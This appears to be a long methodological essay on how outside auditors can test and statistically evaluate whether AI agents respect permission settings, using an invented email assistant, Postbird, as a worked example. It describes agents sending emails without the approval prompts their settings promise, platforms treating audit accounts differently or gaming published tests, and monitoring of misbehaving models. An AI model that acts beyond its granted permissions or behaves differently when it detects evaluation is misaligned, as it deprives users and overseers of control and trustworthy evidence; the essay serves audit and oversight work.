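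There is some evidence that an embedded assessor can contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds, and it published this disagreement although Anthropic had the right to redact. This is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major product, since Anthropic could still end the arrangement. The revocable access seems a more serious problem than friendships between assessors and company staff, because a company could choose an assessor with fewer friends on its staff but would still have the power to end that assessor's access.

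Assessors may also have little to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around structured risk claims, which companies would first have to write down.

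Permissions are much easier to audit. An auditor can count the events behind a claim such as "In November, no email left an account set to 'always ask' without a recorded approval", and publishing the answer would reveal few trade secrets. An embedded assessor could compare the platform's log with deliveries to a sample of consenting users' mailboxes. OpenAI's first assessments won't do this, because they concentrate on models during training and internal use. The closest is a planned METR study of how well OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaving models. METR could use similar methods to test the automatic reviewers that approve actions for customers.

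## How much does a single observation prove?

An outside auditor who records an agent sending one email without a required approval prompt has shown that the agent can skip the prompt, but only under those conditions on that day. The behaviour may be rare, since the evidence comes from one account. The company may not have intended it, because a bug and a deliberate exception can look the same from outside, and may have fixed it soon afterwards. Michael and Roesner reproduced Claude's unapproved email draft in June and July, which is strong evidence of how Claude behaved in those months but only weak evidence of how it behaved in December.

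### Twenty clean runs

Absence is much harder to prove. Suppose an agent skips a required prompt with probability *p* on every run, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

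| Clean runs, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the agent skipped the prompt more than 13.9% of the time, an auditor would see twenty clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. The 13.9% is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. For more than about 30 runs, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs.

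At ten minutes a run, lowering the limit to 1% takes about 50 hours for one task under one setting. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 500 hours, and a popular assistant with that failure rate could still send many unapproved emails a day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that for sufficiently rare harms, no practical number of clean tests is informative, and other kinds of evidence are needed. For permissions, that evidence could be source code or the company's internal records.

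The limit also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any "zero events" claim how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If an auditor catches only half of the unapproved emails, perhaps because they watch the chat window but never check the mailbox, the limit after twenty apparently clean runs is 27.8%. A published failure rate of "0%" means little without the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers also need to know the rounding rule to tell whether the count was exactly zero.

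### When twenty runs count as one

Runs on the same account may share a cause, such as a saved approval or a feature the company has switched on for that account. Suppose a platform never shows the prompt on 10% of accounts and always shows it on the rest. An auditor who does twenty runs on one account has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, compared with 12% for one run on each of twenty accounts. The auditor therefore learns about as much about other accounts from twenty runs on one account as from a single run.

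Repeating the same task causes a similar problem. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of an agent on 87 tasks, in which about 78% of the variation in results was between tasks and the rest was between repeats of the same task. An auditor who repeats "Send Anna the invoice" twenty times can therefore learn a lot about how the agent handles that request, but very little about how it handles "Deal with Anna's message".

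Using varied tasks helps, but each new task may reveal a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing. After each test, the tester updates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure, and stops once that limit is low enough. In its simplest form, the method requires test cases drawn at random from the situations that the claim covers. An auditor who makes up the tasks can't guarantee this, because nobody outside the company knows what a typical request looks like.

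### Six other explanations

Suppose an assistant sends an email without showing an approval prompt, although its menu says "Needs approval". The auditor should check for more ordinary explanations before accusing the company of breaking its own rule.

| Explanation | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model randomness | Repeat the exact task in new sessions on the same account, on the same day | The prompt appears in some runs and not in others |
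| Staged release | Run the task on several new accounts with the same plan, region and settings, on the same day | Each account behaves consistently, but the accounts differ |
| Remembered setting | Clear saved approvals and memories on the affected account, reconnect the mailbox and try again | The prompt returns |
| Administrator's policy | Compare accounts inside the organisation with a personal account, and ask the administrator for the policy | Only the organisation's accounts skip the prompt, and the policy allows it |
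| Changed version | Repeat the task on the original account and an untouched second account at a later date, noting the version each time | Both accounts change between the same two dates |
| Auditor's error | Ask a second person to check the recording and follow the written steps from the beginning | The recording shows a prompt or a wrong setting, or the second person's result differs every time |

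It makes sense to check the recording first, because that takes minutes. A saved approval, an administrator's policy or a mistake by the auditor could mean that the platform broke no rule. Randomness, a staged release or a new version affects how widely the finding applies and how long it remains true, but the email still went out without the approval described in the menu.

Randomness is common enough that an auditor should expect it. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score hardly changed between runs, so the average alone would have made it look very consistent. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answering agents averaged between two and four different sequences of actions in ten attempts at the same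 task.

Failing to reproduce a missing prompt is weak evidence against the original finding. If the agent skips the prompt 10% of the time, three repeats will all show the prompt 73% of the time. An auditor needs 29 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the problem again.

If a fixed rule in the software controls the prompt, the model's randomness should affect only whether the agent tries to send the email. If an automatic reviewer controls it instead, the reviewer's decision can vary too. An outsider may also be unable to tell a staged release from randomness if the company assigns a new feature by session instead of by account.

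### The TikTok replication

Audit findings can also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits of the app's "For You" feed, mainly those by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues. The earlier researchers studied how much TikTok's recommendations depend on a user's location, likes, follows and time spent watching each video.

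Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of new accounts on TikTok's website. One account in each pair was a control, and the other usually differed from it in one way, such as liking certain videos or appearing to be in Germany. Each account was supposed to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The team tested 17 set-ups in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's audit.

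| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Which action affects the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Does watching for longer matter? | Little, beyond 75% of the video's length | Yes, strongly at four times its length |
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | 35% | 10% |
| How many videos match the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

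Three of the four answers changed, but not necessarily because TikTok changed its algorithm. The researchers used European data-protection law to request the records TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing history was almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. TikTok may therefore have ignored the follows, which would make the effect of following look weaker than it is. The earlier work was also flawed, because in some set-ups the accounts watched a smaller share of the videos' length when they were supposed to like them than when they were not.

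The results also depended heavily on how similarity was measured. Under a strict measure, most accounts in different countries had feeds with very little in common, but under a looser one the feeds were about 65% similar.

The replication took about nine person-months. One earlier team had published incomplete code, and the link to the other team's code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. TikTok changed the structure of its pages several times during the study, which broke the researchers' software. It also banned five accounts before the audit ended and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Some of the servers they rented to disguise their location weren't in the advertised country, which may have triggered bans.

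The team reached the same conclusions when it repeated some set-ups within a short period, so the method was stable over weeks, even though the findings didn't hold for years.

Auditors of agents can avoid some of these problems. They control what is in the test mailbox, so a new trend or an election won't change the test, and they don't need a measure of similarity to judge whether something was "sent without a prompt". But they still need to publish their exact prompts and code, because agent products also change quickly and companies can ban test accounts. The missing likes and follows suggest that auditors should also reload the settings page after changing a permission, preferably on another device, to confirm that the platform has saved the change.

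### Platforms that recognise an audit

A platform could also treat auditors differently from ordinary users. A new account with a nearly empty mailbox and twenty identical requests doesn't look like a normal customer's, and the company could make its agent more cautious when handling that account. Systems that guard against abuse may also restrict such an account automatically. Michael and Roesner's tests weren't designed to detect either possibility.

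One well-documented example comes from advertising. According to internal documents seen by Reuters (2025), Japanese regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads, as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms people used to find scam ads, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. By the end, they had found none for four days. A Meta spokesman denied that this was misleading, saying the company had also removed the ads from its platforms. The deletions probably protected some users, but they also made those searches a poor guide to how common scams were elsewhere on Meta's platforms.

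*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that knows an auditor's method and pass mark, and improves its score without reducing the harm. An agent company in that position could add prompts for the exact tasks in a published test but not for similar actions.

It may take very little manipulation to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an auditor who checks whether a system gives favourable answers equally often to two groups. If the gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit and the auditor sends 400 queries, split evenly, the company can pass by altering just two answers. The auditor can include check queries whose true answers they already know. The chance of catching the company is then:

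*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k*

In this formula, *m* is the number of altered answers, *n* the number of queries, *k* the number of check queries, and *q* the chance that the company can't tell a check query from other queries. With 20 perfectly disguised check queries, the auditor has a 9.5% chance of detecting any alteration if the company alters two answers, and an 88% chance if it alters 40. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the real audit inside a much larger set of queries, so that the company has to alter many more answers to be sure of passing. The company has to answer the whole set for this to work, which a regulator might be able to demand but an ordinary auditor can't.

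Secrecy matters because a company that knows which answers the auditor considers plausible can always produce a set of answers that looks both fair and honest. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* and recommend private reference data. Even with private data, the amount of unfairness a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of four cases in their simulated audits, which used up to 5,000 queries.

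A second source of evidence can help more than extra queries. If the company controls the auditor's only source and alters the answers consistently, the auditor can't detect the manipulation, according to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023). The paper simulates a company that has flipped 32% of its unfavourable answers about women. Checking 127 answers against an independent but imperfect source gave the auditor a 70% chance of detecting this. The auditor also has to measure the second source's error rate without relying on the company, which could otherwise pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

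Auditors can check what test accounts show about agent permissions against records from ordinary users. If test accounts always get a permission prompt and users with the same version and settings often don't, the platform is treating the two groups differently. This doesn't prove deception, because the users may have approvals they saved earlier.

An auditor also cannot prove manipulation just by showing that an agent behaved inconsistently, because an honest agent can show a prompt on Monday and skip it on Tuesday. The auditor has to compare how often the agent shows the prompt with how often it skips it. Some of the theory, including *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), instead assumes that a platform never changes its answer to a repeated query.

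A company has good reason to hide missing prompts but little reason to fake them, so possible manipulation weakens the evidence from clean runs much more than the evidence from a recorded failure. A one-off audit, even a secret one, also can't detect changes the company makes afterward.

### A complete observation record

An observation record should let a stranger repeat the test and check each ordinary explanation for the result. It needs both a description and raw evidence, such as the notes, screenshots and videos that Michael and Roesner kept of their tests.

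The record below is for an invented assistant called Postbird. Its conclusion is deliberately narrow because three missing prompts in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, even for this one task on one account.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | December 2, 2026, 09:10–17:40 UTC |
| Documented rule | "Postbird asks before sending when you choose Needs approval"; copy of the help page saved at 09:02 |
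| Product and version | Postbird web app 8.4.1; model name as shown in the menu; version of any automatic reviewer unknown |
| Account | Individual paid plan, United States, opened November 30 in the auditor's own name; no administrator |
| Environment | Windows 11, new private browser window for each run, no proxy server |
| Settings | Manual approval mode; sending set to "Needs approval"; confirmed on a second device before and after the test |
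| History | No earlier tasks, no saved approvals, memory off |
| Connected services | One test mailbox with permission to read, write and send; nobody else uses it |
| Exact task | "Deal with Anna's message." Anna's address belongs to the auditor, and her message asks for an invoice |
| Expected result | A prompt before any reply leaves the mailbox |
| Observed result | 20 attempts to send in 20 new sessions: 17 with a prompt, 3 sent without one |
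| Control runs | "Always allow": 5 of 5 sent without a prompt; "Blocked": 0 of 5 sent |
| Second account | Same plan, settings and day: 2 of 20 sent without a prompt |
| Independent repeat | A colleague followed the written steps on December 3, on the same version: 1 of 10 sent without a prompt |
| Raw evidence | Screen recordings of every run, settings screenshots, browser log, and the emails as received with their technical headers |
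| Explanations still open | An automatic reviewer may have approved the emails, or the prompt may have failed to appear; different treatment of test accounts not checked |
| Conclusion | Postbird 8.4.1 can send an email without the prompt that its help page promises |
| Contact with the company | Reported December 3; no reply by December 4 |
| Next test | January 4, 2027, or the next version, whichever comes first |

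## How can many observations be combined into reliable evidence?

One good record of a missing approval prompt shows that an agent can skip it. To say how often that happens, or on which accounts, an auditor needs many records, and a simple count of them can mislead badly. Several may describe the same event, some will be wrong, and the people who supplied them may not be typical users. A sensible order of work is:

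1. Fix the question and the population it concerns.
2. Write down which records will count, before looking at them.
3. Merge records of the same event.
4. Have two people code the records separately.
5. Measure how well they agree.
6. Correct the totals for known coding errors.
7. Weight the sample to match the population.
8. Fit a model that allows for records from the same account, version or platform.
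9. Report the uncertainty, including what comes from people who sent nothing.

The first two steps stop an auditor from adjusting the question to suit the data. "How often does the assistant send email without asking?" could mean the share of emails, accounts or users, on one version or on all of them. The study of public repositories by Kapner and colleagues shows how much such choices matter. With all 31 rules, their scanner flagged 25.5% of agent setups. Keeping only six rules lowered the figure to 18.9%, while reviewing the disputed cases one by one lowered it by only about half a point. They chose the six rules using the same repositories they reported on. An auditor who publishes the rules in advance can't be suspected of picking those that give the most striking number.

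### One event, one record

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) combines 602 candidate reports of agent failures and vulnerabilities into 487 records by merging 115 duplicates. The reports came from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. The researchers flagged reports as possible duplicates if they had the same identifier, source or quotation, a matching vendor and date, or a similar title. A curator then checked each proposed match.

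Copies add almost nothing to the evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A user then posts a complaint that is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The rule for updating is:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of the report if it is false)*

The odds become 5 to 4, a probability of 56%. If a second user independently has the same experience, the odds rise to 25 to 4, or 86%. But if nine websites repeat the first complaint, the probability stays at 56%, because they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Treating the ten reports as independent would make the claim look practically certain. If one of those websites ran its own test, only that test counts as a new record.

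The number of reports can also depend on who collects them. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a single prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on one incident. One contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

Records can depend on each other even after merging. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in 24%. The 95% interval is 20% to 29% if the records are independent, but it widened to 15% to 38% when they treated all records from the same website as a block. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and without them the share rises to 31%. The registry's share therefore depends heavily on who publishes, and Kumar and colleagues decline to use it to estimate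 how often agents cause harm.

### What agreement between coders proves

Two people should classify every record without seeing each other's answers and, where possible, without knowing which company's product it concerns. Kumar and colleagues rightly publish no agreement statistic for the incident registry, because the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

Raw agreement can flatter the coders. Suppose two people each watch 100 recordings and decide whether an approval prompt appeared. Each finds five missing prompts, but never in the same recording. They agree on 90 of the 100 recordings, which sounds good, yet they haven't agreed on a single missing prompt. Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with what chance alone would produce:

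*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The two coders agree on 90% of recordings, and each answers "prompt shown" 95% of the time. They would both give that answer by chance for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of recordings, and both answer "missing" for another 0.25%. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If both coders had answered "missing" half the time, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

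Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, it can be low even when the coders agree on most cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes how this happens when one answer is very common. An auditor should publish the four counts behind kappa (both "shown", both "missing", and the two kinds of disagreement) so that readers can tell whether a low value reflects frequent disagreement or one very common answer.

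A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between two raters, from validity, which is agreement with a trusted standard. Two coders who follow the same mistaken instruction will agree with each other and both be wrong, as happened when the two programs misread Claude Code's rule for `find`.

Using several AI models as coders doesn't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges, made from five models with two styles of prompt each, choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is:

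*effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5*

More accurate models can be more likely to make the same mistakes. Judges based on GPT, Claude and Grok were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among those from one company. Choosing models from several companies is therefore not a dependable solution. Combining strong models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence.

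The auditor needs to check a sample of records against evidence other than a coder's opinion. For a missing prompt, that evidence could be the screen recording and the email that arrived in the test mailbox. The sample has to include records that both coders passed as normal, because otherwise nobody will find the failures they both missed.

### Correcting for coding errors

Such a check gives two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coding catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. With these, the auditor can use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978 that Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain for medical researchers:

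*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a program flags 30% of 1,000 records as missing a required prompt. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95. The corrected share is:

*(0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.85 ≈ 29.4%*

The correction is small because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Of about 294 true cases, the program catches 265 and misses 29. It also wrongly flags 35 of the other 706 records, so it flags 300 in total. The overall share is nearly right, but more than one in ten flagged records is a mistake, so the auditor shouldn't publish the list without checking it.

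For rarer behaviour, the same program's raw results would be badly misleading. If it flags 6% of records, the corrected share is (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 1.2%, because more than four in five of the flags are false. If it flags less than 5%, the formula gives a negative number, which means either that chance has produced an unusually low count or that the assumed specificity is wrong for these records.

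The correction can be very uncertain when the validation sample is small. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. An auditor who validates a program by hand-checking thirty ordinary records will face similar uncertainty.

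No formula can turn a count of zero into reliable evidence if the detector misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged nothing in a batch of real conversations with a transaction agent, although it could recognise only about a fifth of known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a 0% result from such a judge can't put an upper bound on the true failure rate without independent human checks.

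Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups of records. A program trained on Claude's menus may misread ChatGPT's, and using one overall figure for both products would then create a false difference between them. The auditor should estimate both sensitivity and specificity separately for each platform.

The auditor's reported uncertainty has to account for errors in both the sample and the validation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study comparing reviews of scientific papers, does this by repeating the calculation 10,000 times. Each repetition draws a new set of papers from the original ones, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity, and recalculates the corrected share. The middle 95% of the results is the uncertainty interval. An agent audit could use the same method with accounts in place of papers.

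### Making the sample resemble the population

Correct labels don't help if the wrong people are in the sample. Suppose 40% of developers and 10% of other users let their assistant send email without approval. Developers make up 80% of the volunteers but only 30% of all users:

*share among volunteers = 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 10% = 34%*

*share among all users = 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19%*

The auditor gets from 34% to 19% by giving each developer a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 and each other volunteer a weight of 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. With 500 volunteers, the 100 who aren't developers then account for almost 90% of the variance of the estimate, so recruiting another hundred of them would reduce the variance far more than recruiting another hundred developers.

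Weighting gets harder as the number of relevant traits grows. An auditor who wants to match occupation, subscription, country, device and experience soon has hundreds of combinations, many with no volunteers in them. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) reviews an alternative that first uses a model to estimate the rate in every combination, drawing on data from similar ones, and then averages those rates, weighting each by its combination's share of the population.

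Both methods need the population shares, which may have to come from the company or a separate survey. They also assume that developers who volunteer behave like developers who don't.

### Two hundred runs worth nineteen

Repeated runs on the same test account can also make results look more precise than they are, because something about the account may affect all of its runs. Suppose an auditor does 20 runs on each of ten accounts. How much evidence the 200 runs provide depends on the within-account correlation. A correlation of 0 means that runs on the same account are no more alike than runs on different accounts, and a correlation of 1 means that every run on an account gives the same result.

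*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard formula for the "design effect", the factor by which such grouping inflates the sample a study needs. With a correlation of 0.5:

*design effect = 1 + (runs per account − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5*

*effective number of runs = 200 / 10.5 ≈ 19*

If the prompt was missing in 30% of the runs, an auditor who ignored the grouping would report a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 21 points.

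More runs on the same accounts barely help. A hundred runs on each of the ten accounts would be worth 19.8 independent runs, and adding more runs could never raise that above 20. Spreading the original 200 runs over 40 accounts, five on each, would be worth 67. The auditor rarely knows the correlation in advance and can't estimate it well from ten accounts, which is another reason to use many accounts with a few runs each.

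The same problem occurs with tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated an agent that tries each of 20 tasks 20 times. Its average success rate was 48%. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points if all 400 attempts counted as independent, but 7.3 points once the calculation allowed for differences between tasks.

### Pooling across versions and platforms

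An auditor with results from several versions of a product can combine them with a hierarchical model. The auditor assumes that each version has its own failure rate and that these rates are scattered around a common average, then estimates both the average and the scatter from the data. This is a compromise between merging all the results, which would hide a single version with a serious fault, and analysing each version alone, which may leave too few runs to learn much.

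*Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluations with little data, uses a model of this kind for groups of related questions. Applied to versions, and for given values of the average and of *d*, its estimate for one version is:

*estimated rate = (failures + d × average rate) / (runs + d)*

Here *d* measures, in runs, how alike the versions are. Suppose the average failure rate is 10% and *d* is 20. A version with no failures in 20 runs gets an estimate of (0 + 2) / 40 = 5%. A version with no failures in 200 runs gets 2 / 220, or 0.9%, because its own record outweighs the average. To cover several platforms, the auditor adds another level, so that versions vary around their platform's average and platform averages vary around an overall average.

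Pooling misleads when a version has changed fundamentally. If the company removes the prompt in a new release and the auditor sees ten failures in ten runs, the same formula gives a failure rate of only (10 + 2) / 30 = 40%, although the prompt is almost certainly gone. An auditor who knows that the company has replaced a fixed rule with an automatic reviewer should put the new version in a separate group. Printing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates also helps readers spot such cases.

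An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Milletarì and Kundu compared an AI model before and after further training on business tasks. Its success rate rose by 14.5 percentage points on banking support but only 3.9 on retail. Even in banking support, the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of these drops may be due to chance.

A statistical model can also produce a comparison that no data supports. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) pools results from nine agent benchmarks, linked by models and agent software that appear in several of them. It warns that when nothing links two groups of results, the statistical model's starting assumptions can still produce an estimate, but the data can't confirm it. If one team tests only Claude and another tests only ChatGPT, any difference in results could come from the products or from how the teams worked. To fix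 this, each team could run some of its tests on the product the other team tested.

### Four sources, one claim

A hierarchical model suits results that measure the same thing. Averaging results from a help page, a test account, a configuration file and a complaint would be meaningless because they measure different things, but they can still be evidence about the same claim.

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. If the approaches agree, their biases are unlikely to explain the agreement. The evidence is particularly strong when the biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions. The paper also requires that the approaches address the same question, allow for differences in timing, and state the expected direction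 of each bias where possible.

For the claim "New accounts ask before sending email", that might look like this:

| Source | What it measures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company promised on a certain date | The product looks more cautious than it is, if the page omits exceptions |
| Test accounts | The menu on a new account, and what happened in the test | Either way, if the company is releasing a feature to some accounts first |
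| Configuration files | The setting in the file | Either way, since another setting can override it |
| User reports | What users noticed and chose to report | The product looks less cautious, since few people report a prompt that worked |

Company documents and user complaints have opposite biases here. If a company admits on a help page that its agent doesn't ask for confirmation on some accounts, and users complain about the same thing, the claim that the agent always asks is probably false. If the company promises a confirmation prompt and users complain that it is missing, the auditor needs test accounts to find out who is right.

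Lawlor and colleagues point out that analysing the same data in five ways isn't triangulation, because flaws in the data affect all five analyses. Two surveys of volunteers from the same forum can share flaws in a similar way. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing the complementary approaches before the work begins, which also stops an auditor from dropping an approach whose results conflict with the others.

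### The people who sent nothing

A sceptic could still object that nobody knows why some people share their settings and others don't, and that weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits such as carelessness or embarrassment.

A large number of observations can still give a wrong answer if the sample is unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of Americans who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week. At one point in April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been, and by May it overestimated the vaccinated share by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses was 14 points too high, even though it was weighted by education and race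 as well as age and sex. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was much closer to the official count.

Bradley and colleagues use a formula that explains why size didn't help:

*error = correlation between responding and the answer × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation of the answers*

Suppose an agent platform has *N* = 10 million users, a quarter of whom bypass permission checks, and *n* = 5,000 people volunteer their settings. If the correlation between volunteering and bypassing is 0.01, the survey overestimates the share who bypass checks by 0.01 × 44.7 × 0.433, or about 19 percentage points. Here 44.7 is √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) and 0.433 is the standard deviation of bypassing. A correlation of 0.01 means that people who bypass the checks are about 2.4 times as likely to volunteer, which is plausible. The estimate from 5,000 volunteers is then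 about as accurate as one from a random sample of five.

Auditors have three reasonable replies, none of which makes the problem disappear.

Auditors can report bounds instead of a single figure. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises publishing exact numbers that depend on unsupported assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude". Suppose an auditor invites a random 1,000 users and 600 reply, 40% of whom let their agents send messages without approval. The true share is between 24%, if none of the other 400 users allow this, and 64%, if all of them do. The gap between the bounds equals the share who didn't reply, so inviting more people won't narrow it unless a larger fraction of them answers. If the auditor assumes that the rate among those who didn't reply is between 20% and 60%, the range narrows to between 32% and 48%, and readers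 can judge the assumption for themselves.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests using such bounds for databases of AI incidents. But if 5,000 out of 10 million users volunteer in response to an open call, the bounds without assumptions run from almost 0% to almost 100%, so the sceptic is right that the volunteers can't establish prevalence.

A better approach is to draw a small probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The company could easily draw one from its list of users. An outsider could put a few questions to an existing panel recruited from random addresses and keep only the people who use agents. Surveying a panel is expensive, so it may be best to do it occasionally and use the results to correct cheaper data. *From case counts to probability sampling* simulates a similar arrangement for epidemics,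 with biased test results every week and a random sample in some weeks.

Company totals, the third option, cover everyone but have their own biases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a company's count of complaints may include several about the same incident. The number of accounts a company bans partly reflects how much it spends on detection, and its criteria for bans can change over time.

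Totals are most useful as denominators, because they allow complaint rates to be compared across groups. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) compares each group's share of reports with its share of the population. Suppose business accounts are 20% of all accounts but submit 35% of the complaints about missing prompts, which makes them over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If they submit at most 1.25 times as many complaints per missing prompt as accounts overall, their true rate of missing prompts is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The method requires the population shares and an assumption about reporting, but not the number of people who stay silent. Dai and colleagues tested it on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where it identified groups already known to suffer more harm.

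*Big data, big problems* (2021), the Facebook survey designers' reply to Bradley and colleagues, also defends large biased samples as a way to follow trends. This works if the bias stays the same, but in the Facebook survey the error grew from only a few points in January. An agent audit faces the same risk, because a news story about an assistant deleting someone's files could change who volunteers overnight.

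### From a forum post to a graded conclusion

Four grades are enough for most claims about permissions:

| Grade | Minimum evidence | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A report that nobody has reproduced | "A user reports that..." |
| Demonstrated | A complete observation record and an independent repeat | "The product can..." |
| Corroborated | Agreement between sources with different weaknesses | "This happens on ordinary users' accounts" |
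| Measured | A probability sample, or a company total that an outsider has verified | "This happens on about x% of accounts" |

The company behind Postbird, the invented email assistant from earlier, promises on its help page that new accounts start with sending set to "Needs approval". A user posts a screenshot of a new account with the setting at "Always allow" and says they never changed it.

The auditor first writes down the claim that some new individual accounts on Postbird's US web app start with "Always allow". The population is all individual accounts opened on that app that month, and a record counts only if the account's owner says they haven't changed the setting. A search finds 14 posts. Ten show the same screenshot, so the auditor counts them as one record. Three concern company accounts, which are outside the population. That leaves two records, and the auditor still treats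 the claim as a lead.

The auditor saves the help page and finds an older copy with the same promise. The two copies show what Postbird told its customers, but not whether it kept the promise.

Next, 40 people each open one account in their own name and record the menu before doing anything else. Twelve are developers, to match the 30% share among Postbird's users. Six accounts start with "Always allow", which a second person confirms from the recordings, and test emails from those six go out without a prompt. These results demonstrate the claim and show that the help page is wrong about at least some accounts. Six out of 40 is 15%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 29% if the 40 accounts are like a random sample. Each person opened only one account, so the interval needs no correction for clustering within accounts.

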